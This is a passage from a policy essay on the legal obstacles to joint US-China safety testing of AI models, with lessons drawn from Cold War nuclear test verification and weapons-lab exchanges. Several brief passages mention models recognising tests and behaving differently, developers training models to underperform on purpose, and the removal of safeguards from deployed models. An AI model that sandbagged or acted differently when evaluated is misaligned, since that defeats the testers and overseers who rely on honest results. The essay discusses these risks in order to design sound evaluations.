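The core technology includes the weights, source code and architecture. ChinaTalk (2026) checked existing models against the conditions and found that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of that. The parameter condition affects more models, because Chinese developers often build very large models that use only a small part of their parameters for any one question. This design reduces the computing power needed but not the number of parameters. ChinaTalk counted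 four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

It's hard to know which models meet the top-ten condition. The draft mentions overall performance, specialised abilities, usage, safety and training efficiency, but doesn't name a ranking body, and rankings often disagree. Because safety is on the list, a good result in a joint safety test could conceivably help place a model in the restricted group.

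The American control on exporting weights also used the 10^26 threshold. China proposed its version about a month before BIS formally deleted the American one, so China, despite its reputation for open models, may soon have a stricter written rule on exporting weights than the United States.

Models that are already public would remain outside the controls, so anyone could keep testing the released Kimi K3 weights, for example. The ministry has promised automatic licences for new open releases, joint research using foreign resources, and work on international standards. It expects to grant these licences almost as soon as a company applies. A joint safety test might qualify as joint research, but the ministry hasn't said so.

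According to Xinhua, MOFCOM told journalists that selling access to a restricted model through an API, app or website would not count as exporting it. This is MOFCOM's most useful concession for testers. Installing the same model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company that installed it on its own cloud servers abroad could get an automatic licence. China's draft therefore treats API access roughly as BIS did before June.

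### Tests that contain controlled knowledge

The draft could also apply to the tests, even when the model is easy to share. It would require a licence for AI tools that find software vulnerabilities if they met certain benchmarks, and it would ban some tools that generate malicious code. Chinese testers who had built good hacking tools to bring out a model's full ability might not be able to send them to CAISI.

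Biology has a similar problem. Akin's list of the proposed prohibitions includes methods for genetically enhancing pathogens and for evolving them by passing them repeatedly through cells or animals. A questionnaire about general virology would probably be safe, but an answer key with working laboratory instructions for these methods might not be. Testers need that sort of detail to tell whether a model's advice would work.

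### A draft with one binding duty

The licensing rules were not final as of early December 2026. The comment period closed on 15 November, and two days later Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* still described the controls as proposed. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also described them as proposed on 3 December, in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). No final version has been announced.

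Companies have had to register exports of listed technologies since 16 October, and this duty will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. They must register before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad or coming under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add other cases. The duty also covers exports already under way at the time of the announcement.

The company must tell the ministry who will receive the technology, which country it is going to and what it is for. According to ChinaTalk, the company must also provide a secrecy grade on the form, along with details of exports made without a contract. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the full answers reprinted by ITHome, a Chinese technology site.

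Early signs suggest that registration, which is not the same as a licence, doesn't take long. On 22 October, six days after the duty to register began, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then released or licensed models abroad, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. But both were ordinary commercial transactions, and the ministry might take longer to process a form that named a US government agency as the recipient.

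### Sending test data out of China

Even if a model stays in China, testing it will produce questions, answers, records of an agent's actions, and scores that someone wants to send abroad. China's Data Security Law of 2021 gives special protection to "important data" and stronger protection to "core data", which concerns national security and the basic workings of the economy. Organisations generally need to pass a government security assessment before sending important data abroad.

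China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Since March 2024, organisations have been able to assume for the purposes of the assessment that their data are not important unless officials have told them or publicly announced otherwise. Answers to a public mathematics test should therefore cause no problem, but a record of an agent breaking into a realistic copy of a Chinese power company's network could count as important data.

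The law also forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. CAISI isn't a law-enforcement agency, so this rule probably wouldn't stop the Chinese side from sending it a report. But if American officials planned to pass the report to the FBI, the Chinese side might reasonably want approval first.

China's law on state secrets could cause a harder problem. Scientific and technical information can be a state secret, and nobody may send secrets abroad without approval. A Chinese expert who drew on secret work to write a biology question could break the law by showing the question to an American. The law also protects "work secrets", information that officials have not classified but think would do harm if leaked. Testers at a state institute might therefore want written clearance even for ordinary records.

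The draft export rules would also restrict models based on their training data. Companies could not export a model that they offer as a service if they had trained it on core data, and would generally need a licence if they had trained it on important data. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that this could apply even if none of the training data left China. One of the exceptions covers models for which important data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, if the company also meets several safety conditions. To use this exception, a developer would have to know its training data well, and would probably have to tell its own government more about them than it would tell the testers.

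The firm also warns that the API exemption covers only technology exports. The rules on personal information, important data and network security still apply to whatever passes through the API.

### Company bans and official warnings

Apart from export licensing, American AI companies officially bar users in China, and China has not approved any American model for public use. MacCarthy reports that Chinese researchers and companies nevertheless use American models widely through proxies abroad, and that the authorities have tolerated it.

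That tolerance may be ending. By July, Chinese authorities had told users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, saying that security flaws let the United States monitor users. A Chinese state laboratory that wanted to test Claude would now have a problem with its own government as well as with Anthropic.

A company's ban is easier to lift than a law. Anthropic or OpenAI could open an account for a named Chinese laboratory and waive its usual terms. But the company would want to know that the US government approved, especially after the agencies' September accusations about distillation. The laboratory would need a similar assurance from the Chinese government.

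American restrictions on Chinese models could also hinder testing. The Defense Department and some other agencies ban these models from government systems, and MacCarthy expects wider bans unless policy changes. CAISI can't test a model it isn't allowed to run, so any general ban would need an exception for testers.

### Three designs under both sets of rules

Suppose CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab want to test two unreleased models, a closed American model and a Chinese model with 2.5 trillion parameters. They could use APIs, put both sets of weights in a data centre in another country, or send testers to each other's developers.

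| Design | American permission | Chinese permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API access | Probably no licence; BIS could demand one by letter | No licence under the draft; data and secrecy rules apply |
| Weights in a neutral data centre | Possibly a BIS licence for the weights; one for the chips in five countries or above 12 million TPP | Probably registration with MOFCOM now, and a licence once the draft is final |
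| Visiting testers | BIS licence if Chinese visitors see controlled technology | Probably no licence if only approved results leave; otherwise as for weights |

API access is the simplest option legally. The American developer keeps its weights in the United States, and Shanghai AI Lab sends questions over the network. Under BIS's older opinions, this is not an export. In the other direction, MOFCOM's exemption covers CAISI's use of the Chinese model, unless the model falls into a prohibited category, for instance because it was trained on core data. But the questions cross a border in both cases, so sensitive ones need clearance from the country where they were written.

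The main uncertainty is how BIS would treat a model with its safeguards switched off, which is the version testers would prefer. BIS acted in June because someone had found a way to remove the safeguards from Anthropic's models. Giving a Chinese laboratory a version without safeguards would raise the same fear more directly.

A neutral data centre raises the most questions, because both developers would send their weights abroad. No export control category now specifically covers the American model's weights, but BIS could still require a licence based on who will use them or for what purpose, and it could send another letter. If the Chinese partner is on the Entity List, the American developer would also need to know whether using the weights without being able to copy them counts as "receiving" them.

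The Chinese model clearly exceeds two trillion parameters. Under the draft, moving its weights abroad would be a restricted export, so the developer would need a licence. The promised automatic licences for a company's own foreign cloud servers might not help, since neither developer would own a neutral site. For now, the developer would probably have to register, because it would be authorising the use of its technology abroad. It could argue that a test is not the kind of use MOFCOM meant, but I would not advise skipping registration on that basis.

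Sending testers avoids moving the weights, but it triggers the rules on sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals. If Chinese testers in California only type questions and read answers, their visit is legally close to API access. If an engineer explains to them how the model works or shows them controlled source code, that may be a deemed export. The company would need to agree with BIS beforehand on what the visitors could see, and then make sure its staff didn't share anything more.

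MOFCOM's controls apply when restricted technology leaves China, so American testers in Beijing should be able to run the model there and take home only scores. They probably couldn't take home detailed notes on its architecture. The draft doesn't specify how much a tester may take home in memory. Visiting government employees would also have to consider China's counter-espionage law, which since 2023 has covered documents and data related to national security even if they aren't classified.

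### Possible remedies

The easiest remedy is to publish as much of the method as possible. Export rules in both countries generally don't cover technology that is already public, so the two sides could freely share test software, scoring rules and harmless sample questions. But they couldn't publish the most dangerous biological questions or the best hacking tools, which are often what make a test useful.

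BIS could create a licence exception for safety testing of unreleased models. The chip rule currently allows only exceptions that BIS provides, so BIS would have to write one specifically for testing. A narrow exception might name the institutions, limit the number of chips, ban training on the model's answers and require everyone to delete the weights afterwards. Testers could then start without waiting for a case-by-case review, and officials would have clear grounds for stopping a test that broke the conditions.

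BIS could also say publicly which models it is concerned about. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use an existing temporary category in the export rules to publish technical thresholds for all developers. This might bring more models under export controls, but a testing team would know before it started whether it needed a licence.

China could do something similar by adding joint safety evaluation to its list of automatic licences. MOFCOM has already promised these licences for joint research and standards work, so the draft would need only a small change. The ministry would still need to specify whether the licence covers the test materials as well as the model, and get the CAC to agree to a simple procedure for sending results abroad.

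A government-to-government agreement could bring these permissions together. Each government could promise to issue the necessary licences by a set date, name an office to clear the data, and protect approved testers from prosecution for work within the agreed limits. The agreement wouldn't by itself override either country's laws. Washington could also promise not to stop an approved test with another letter like the June one, except in an emergency. Beijing would probably want that promise in writing, and Washington would want a similar promise that MOFCOM wouldn't use its power to add registration requirements during a test.

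## What nuclear test monitoring and laboratory exchanges teach

Rival governments have given each other's experts access to closely guarded technology before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each allowed the other's scientists to measure one of its nuclear explosions. In the 1990s American and Chinese weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories. Some of these efforts worked, and others failed for reasons that had little to do with the science.

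### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 American and Soviet negotiators were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Tests in the air or the sea were fairly easy to monitor, because they released radioactive debris or sound waves that travelled a long way. But if a country buried a test deeply enough, the only evidence that reached other countries was shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause.

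Experts at the time relied on a method called first motion to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, and the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. Background noise often hides the first movement, so a seismologist can't tell which way it went.

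Some tremors each year would therefore be impossible to classify as earthquakes or explosions, and Washington wanted inspectors to visit some of them. The number of unclassified tremors depended on how many earthquakes there were, how small a tremor the stations could identify, and how big an explosion it took to produce a tremor of that size. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, show how much the estimates changed. In 1958 experts thought that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look like a 5-kiloton explosion (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). Within months, a US Air Force seismologist told Congress that the figure was probably 700 to 3,000, with 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s it was clear that the correct number for those two countries was about zero.

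One cause of the error was the formula for converting a tremor's magnitude, m, into an explosion's yield in kilotons, Y. The Americans had worked it out from very few explosions, nearly all in Nevada. For a tremor of magnitude 4.75, the limit that the United States proposed in 1960, the old formula and two later ones give very different answers:

- the formula in use in 1960, m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y: about 19 kilotons
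- a 1981 formula for Nevada, m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y: about 10 kilotons
- a 1992 formula for the main Soviet test site, m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y: about 2.5 kilotons

Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets them through. American monitors could therefore detect much smaller Soviet tests than they realised.

The United States and the Soviet Union had argued for years over how many inspections to allow. According to TIME, the United States wanted 20 a year in 1960, and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in spies. By February 1963, the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union was again talking about two or three.

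A rough calculation shows how much difference seven inspections would make compared with three. By 1962 American researchers expected 10 to 15 unidentified Soviet tremors of magnitude 4.75 or more each year. Suppose there were 12, one was a secret test, and inspectors chose at random. Three inspections would have a 25 percent chance of reaching the test site, and seven would have a 58 percent chance. If three of the 12 were secret tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be 62 percent with three inspections and 95 percent with seven. Real inspectors would do better because they would pick the most suspicious tremors.

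Seven was clearly better than three, but neither government could use seismology to decide how much risk to accept. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, makes this point in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay for the national-security site War on the Rocks. He describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should tolerate.

President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, looked for a way around the deadlock. About 73 percent of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner suggested a quota of 15 inspections over five years for the whole country and another 10 for the Kuriles alone. The Soviet Union could keep its figure of three a year for the sensitive areas, and the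 Americans would still get an average of five a year. He also thought Washington could concede on automatic seismic stations, where the two sides were again stuck at three against seven, because the stations added little.

A compromise on the number of inspections would probably not have been enough. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*, the American negotiator listed inspection procedures as a separate issue. The treaty the governments signed that summer did not ban underground tests, and countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

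Seismologists found a much better way to tell explosions from earthquakes just too late for the 1963 test ban negotiations. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are about six times larger. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s, monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963.

### Seismometers beside the test sites

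In 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations near each country's main test site to try to settle the argument about verification.

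*The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987), a talk by the physicist who led the project, describes how the group raised about $1 million in three weeks and obtained an American export licence in little more than a week. The first station in Kazakhstan opened on 9 July, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. American and Soviet scientists ran them together.

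Both governments then limited what the visitors could see. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987 and required the stations to shut down for each explosion. An official flew in a few days before each test to seal the instruments and returned the day after. The scientists had trouble getting back to restart them, so in the first weeks the stations were off about half the time. In July 1986 Cochran had told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that he expected the Soviet government to leave the stations running.

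The project was still useful without recordings of Soviet tests. It was meant to show that stations inside the country could detect a secret explosion, so the scientists needed to know how well the rock carried seismic waves and how much background noise there was. They could learn this from earthquakes, mining blasts and American tests in Nevada, and in September 1987 they also set off three large chemical explosions of their own. By sealing the stations, the Soviet side also gave the Americans advance notice of its tests, which it had never done before.

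The American government would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada stations unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring method. If they declined, they could stay for only seven days. The two teams ended up meeting in California and choosing the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps. Cochran complained that American scientists had more freedom to do this research in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists had in the United States.

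The Natural Resources Defense Council was campaigning for a test ban, so its account of the administration's motives is one-sided. Its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) credits the project with helping to persuade the House of Representatives to vote for a one-year halt to all but the smallest tests, though Congress later dropped the measure. In 1988 American universities and the US Geological Survey began a larger programme with the Soviet Academy and planned about 20 stations.

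### The Joint Verification Experiment

Meanwhile, the two governments were arguing about an older treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country had ratified it, but both said they were complying. From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

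The accusations stemmed from the difference between Nevada and Kazakhstan. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) explains that an American scientific panel accepted in 1977 that Soviet tests looked larger than they were and that the estimates needed correcting. To be cautious, the panel recommended only about half the correction the data supported. This made the Americans less likely to miss a violation, but it also made legal tests near the limit look illegal.

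The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments record how fast the cable gets shorter, which shows how fast the shock wave is spreading. Technicians use that speed to estimate the yield.

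| | Seismic measurement | CORRTEX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the instruments are | Up to thousands of kilometres away | About ten metres from the bomb |
| Claimed accuracy | Within a factor of 2, using one type of wave | Within a factor of 1.3 |
| What the host must provide | Nothing, though data from past tests help | Advance notice, access and details of how the bomb is placed |
| Can it find a secret test? | Yes | No |

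Seismologists could reduce the factor of 2 uncertainty by combining different types of wave. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, combining them gives a factor of K^(1/√n). Two methods bring a factor of 2 down to 1.6, and three bring it down to 1.5. Stations inside the country and a few explosions of known size would reduce the uncertainty further. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 study for Congress, concluded that CORRTEX would not be much better than well-calibrated seismic measurements.

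CORRTEX also depended on the host's honesty. A one-metre error in the distance between the cable and a 150-kiloton bomb would change the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. According to Cochran, Soviet experts argued that a method needing so much reliable information from the host was useless against a host who cheated.

The governments decided to try both methods. Under their December 1987 agreement, each side would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site, using either method, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

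The Nevada result embarrassed Washington, which had spent years treating readings above the treaty limit of 150 kilotons for Soviet tests as evidence of cheating. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the American bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons. The Soviet news agency TASS said that Soviet seismic stations, which the Americans had called unreliable, put it at 140 kilotons. The State Department insisted that the test was within the limit, and it probably was. Given CORRTEX's claimed accuracy, a 140-kiloton explosion could produce a reading of up to about 180 kilotons.

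Each side saw much of the other's test site. Soviet scientists watched the American measurement from inside the Nevada site, and Americans worked beside the container holding the Soviet bomb before it went underground. The Soviet Union also gave the US government the yields of five past tests. The US government then refused to publish those yields or that of the Kazakhstan explosion, reportedly against Soviet wishes, so independent seismologists could not use them to check their methods.

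On the day of the second explosion, the Reagan administration said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

The protocol that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1990 used both methods. When one country planned a test of more than 50 kilotons, the other could measure it with a cable and record it at agreed seismic stations inside the testing country. For tests above 35 kilotons, the other country could send inspectors to the site. The testing country could fit the cable equipment with a device to block signals that might reveal the bomb's design. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was the first under which the two countries agreed to share data from their testing programmes.

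The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so the Americans never applied the new rules to a Soviet test.

Van der Vink and Paine, who worked for a seismology consortium and for NRDC, think this was partly intentional. CORRTEX can't detect secret tests, so it was no help in monitoring a complete ban, and years of arguing about it took up time that negotiators could have spent on a ban. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some people in the government saw these limitations as virtues. The agencies that judged whether a ban was verifiable also wanted to keep testing.

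Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, more than any measuring procedure, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Both sides trace the later cooperation between their weapons laboratories to this experiment.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

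Inspecting a warhead is harder than measuring an explosion, because the evidence that a warhead is genuine also reveals how it works. Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, so a good detector outside a closed container can show what kind of plutonium is inside and roughly how much, both of which may be secret.

An information barrier puts a simple computer between the detector and the inspector. The two sides first agree on a few attributes, such as whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than a certain amount of it. The computer checks the readings against these attributes, shows the inspector only a green or red light, and erases the data.

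Both sides then have to trust the box. The host worries that it will store or leak the readings, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to turn green regardless of what is in the container. The usual remedy is to design the box together from simple parts and make several copies. The inspector chooses one at random to use and another to take apart. Both sides can also test the box on an unclassified source, where they know whether the light should turn green.

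In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) developed the basic method for checking plutonium from dismantled weapons and drafted a model legal agreement, but neither country ever put its material under the system. The method also cannot show that plutonium came from a warhead, because a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass all three of its checks.

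Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain could not legally show it how to make them, so they swapped roles for their first big exercise, in 2009. Norway played a country dismantling a warhead, and Britain supplied the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. This let the two countries rehearse access, searches and arguments over equipment with no real secrets on site. They later built an information barrier together.

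In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that would not need a computer to handle the secret. It uses an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. An inspector fires neutrons through the object at a set of detectors, which count the ones that get through. The pattern of counts would normally reveal the design, so the host secretly preloads the detectors with counts that cancel it out.

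Suppose a detector behind a genuine warhead would count T neutrons. The host preloads it with N − T, where N is a total both sides have agreed on. After the measurement, the detector shows (N − T) + T = N. If every detector shows N, apart from random variation, the inspector knows the object matches but has learned nothing about T. A fake would let through a different number of neutrons, so the totals would differ from N.

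The host could cheat by preloading the detectors so that the fake passes. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses one for the object and the other for a warhead known to be genuine. A rigged set has an even chance of being used on the genuine warhead, where it gives the wrong total. After five rounds, a cheating host has at most a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected. Researchers later demonstrated the idea on arrangements of metal cubes, which is still far from using it on weapons.

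Lawfare has compared computing methods that reveal only the result of a calculation on private data to human weapons inspectors, and such methods could play a similar part in AI testing. But an information barrier can only test for something both sides have already defined, and the definition for plutonium came mostly from physics.

### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

American and Chinese nuclear scientists began quietly visiting each other's laboratories in the 1980s. In 1994, a formal programme began linking the three main American weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. American officials suggested starting with arms control and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, then adding other subjects case by case.

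The Americans offered what they knew about tracking nuclear material and monitoring arms agreements. In 1998, at a civilian institute in Beijing, the two sides demonstrated a system for protecting and accounting for nuclear material. The American Foreign Service Association reports that China let visitors from an American weapons laboratory and the Energy Department see nearly all of its nuclear weapons facilities, including the Lop Nur test site. The visitors learned about the rock and the depth of the tunnels, which Washington had not known in the case of Kazakhstan. This knowledge later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely.

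The exchanges were suspended amid an American spy scandal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported on 25 May 1999 that China had stolen secret information on seven American warheads. The Cox Report also alleged that Chinese scientists had used their laboratory visits to collect intelligence.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which took part in the exchanges, disputed the Cox report. Its *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999) argues that elaborate controls had protected American secrets from the beginning, and that the programme had only just begun to produce benefits. Livermore was defending its own work, but outside scholars also criticised the Cox report. *The Cox Committee Report*, by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), found problems with the committee's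 facts, evidence and inferences. The government's espionage case against Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos physicist, also collapsed.

The exchanges ended despite these controls. Their organisers could describe the controls to a suspicious Congress, but they couldn't prove that no Chinese visitor had ever learned anything useful. The scandal led to a new agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, whose staff now test Anthropic's models for nuclear risks.

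Cooperation resumed slowly and mostly on the civilian side. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still calling for the laboratory exchanges to restart with less sensitive activities, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Two years later China opened a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, built with help from the US Energy Department. The two countries also helped Ghana and Nigeria convert Chinese-built research reactors to run on uranium unsuitable for bombs. These projects let the two sides work together without visiting each other's weapons laboratories.

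### How a model differs from a bomb

In 1988 two methods of measuring the same bomb's yield gave about 140 kilotons and about 160, but both governments accepted that it had a yield and that kilotons were the right unit. AI testers have no such unit, and their set-up affects a model's score, whereas a bomb's yield doesn't depend on how skilfully someone measures it. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAISI gave the same DeepSeek model hacking scores ten points apart, and neither score has to be wrong.

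AI models are also harder to verify than warheads because developers can copy and update them. Inspectors can seal a warhead and count it again next year, but a developer can hand over one copy of a model and keep a thousand others, or change the model the week after the test. Models have also sometimes recognised a test and behaved differently, a problem that does not arise when measuring a nuclear explosion.

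Software is easier to test in some ways. Both sides can test identical copies at the same time and repeat a test thousands of times at modest cost, whereas the scientists in 1988 could measure each explosion only once.

Some critics, including the National Institute for Public Policy, reject the nuclear comparison altogether. The Institute calls it a category error to treat AI, a general-purpose technology, as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. The objection is fair against a treaty that limits how many models a country may have, but weaker against a joint safety test, which only has to establish what one model can do. Much of the writing on nuclear lessons, such as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), is about agreements on AI development, where inspectors would at least have large numbers of physical chips to look for.

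Daley accepts the comparison but draws a discouraging conclusion from it. He considers an agreement under which each country would declare its largest training runs. To check a declaration, monitors might need data on chips, networks and workloads, but the same data could reveal how quickly the country can assemble computing power or where its systems are weak. The country would therefore withhold some of it. The missing data would leave doubts about compliance, which opponents at home would use to demand closer monitoring, and that would renew the fear of spying. Better AI analysis could speed up this cycle because it extracts more information from the same data.

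His remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the answer from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what was collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

The same could happen with a model test. A full record of an agent's actions helps the testers see whether a low score came from the model or from their own mistakes, but it also shows the developer's rivals how the model solves problems. Nuclear test monitoring suggests that the cycle isn't inevitable. When the American seismologists recorded Nevada explosions from Kazakhstan, they learned how to judge Soviet tests better without observing one. Some kinds of assurance require very little from the other side, and a test organiser should look for those first.

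### Technical work before an agreement

Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, thinks AI specialists should prepare their methods now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), he and James McKeon argue that politics has held back nuclear verification more than technology has. Even so, the events of 1963 suggest that technical work should not wait for the politics to improve. Kennedy and Khrushchev apparently both wanted a complete test ban, but the best method for monitoring one arrived a few years too late.

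Daley's more successful example is the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring a complete nuclear test ban. When governments negotiated the ban in the 1990s, they could use much of the group's work. AI changes too fast for a two-decade schedule, so Daley wants short cycles of testing that begin with unofficial or parallel exercises.

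In November 2026, a group that included Chinese, American and European researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how China and the United States might verify AI commitments. They examine how to turn broad safety goals into claims that someone can check. They consider oversight, mathematical proof and technical infrastructure as ways to check these claims, and say the methods vary in maturity.

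Technical work can also do harm if one side does it alone. In 1959 American scientists told the Soviet delegation that a country could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, perhaps cutting the signal by a factor of 300. The idea was sound, though other American experts thought the reduction would be closer to a factor of ten. Soviet negotiators were outraged and asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to break it. A team that studies how developers might fake an AI test should expect the same reaction unless it involves the other side from the start.

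### Rules for a test organiser

Suppose that CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory are planning a joint test. The nuclear cases suggest some practical rules:

1. Write down one claim and agree in advance what result would confirm it. The claim might be that a model completes a simulated cyberattack in at least 30 percent of attempts. Ten attempts would be too few, because a model that really succeeds 20 percent of the time would reach three successes about a third of the time. With 100 attempts, it would reach 30 only about 1 percent of the time.

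2. Calibrate on a model that both sides already have. The laboratories could start with the DeepSeek model and compare their procedures until they understand the ten-point gap. Otherwise they may repeat the American mistake of applying a Nevada formula to Kazakhstan.

3. Rehearse with nothing at stake. CAISI could play the developer, using a harmless open model with a made-up secret hidden in it, while the Shanghai team tries to carry out the test and also find the secret. Then they could swap roles.

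4. Let the visiting side make some choices at random, such as which questions to draw from an agreed pool or which of several identical test machines to use. The host then can't prepare for only one version of the test.

5. Agree on what the host may switch off, and record each time it does so. The sealed seismometers did not ruin the 1986 project, because everyone knew when they were off and the scientists had other data to collect.

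6. Get visas and licences for both teams before either one travels, so that neither government can use them as leverage halfway through.

7. Keep a joint record of what each side showed the other, and have security officials from both countries review it at the time. Livermore had controls on its exchanges with China but still had to defend them after the accusations were public. A record that both governments had already approved would give officials something better to show Congress.

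## Giving a rival access without giving away the model or the test

Before CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could follow those rules, someone would have to put the model and the questions on the same computer. The developer doesn't want to hand over its weights because it can't take back a copy. The testers don't want to hand over their questions because some are hazardous in themselves, and because a developer that has seen them can train its model to do well on them, or to do badly on purpose.

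Published weights avoid this problem, but with a closed or unreleased model, both sides have something to protect. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the usual compromise, in which the developer promises by contract not to log the questions. Such promises have long kept test questions confidential, but the testers must trust the developer not to let any question leak into later training. An American company and a Chinese state laboratory would have little reason to trust each other this much, and no obvious court to enforce the contract.

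### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The nearest case of rivals agreeing to be tested is between two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results that August. They tested through APIs, and each relaxed some of its safeguards for the other. Neither handed over its model weights, but each company's test questions passed through the other's servers.

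In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to agree on a more formal arrangement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September. Lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year, according to 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

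Accounts of the outcome differ. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* relays a report that it was unclear whether the companies had finalised the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* describes a deal they nearly reached. Ehsan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, which relies on a second-hand summary, reports that the companies got as far as contracts, then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

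Ehsan suggests two obstacles, the risk of distillation and liability, though neither has been reported as a cause. If a company releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing, the warning is evidence that the company knew of the risk. The first company to accept such tests takes on a legal risk that companies staying out avoid, so Ehsan doubts that voluntary cross-testing can last.

The terms were modest: they covered models that anyone could already buy, and both companies are subject to American courts. If the companies couldn't sign even those terms, an agreement between an American developer and a Chinese laboratory on unreleased models looks much harder. But the 2025 tests did go ahead, which suggests that companies may accept a single exercise on public models more readily than a binding right to test.

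### Four ways to give access

API access reveals the least about the model. The developer keeps the weights and the machines and shares only the model's answers, though a rival could use those to train its own model through distillation. The developer sees every question in plain text, so *Double Blind Evals* rules out ordinary APIs for private tests. The testers also can't confirm which model is answering.

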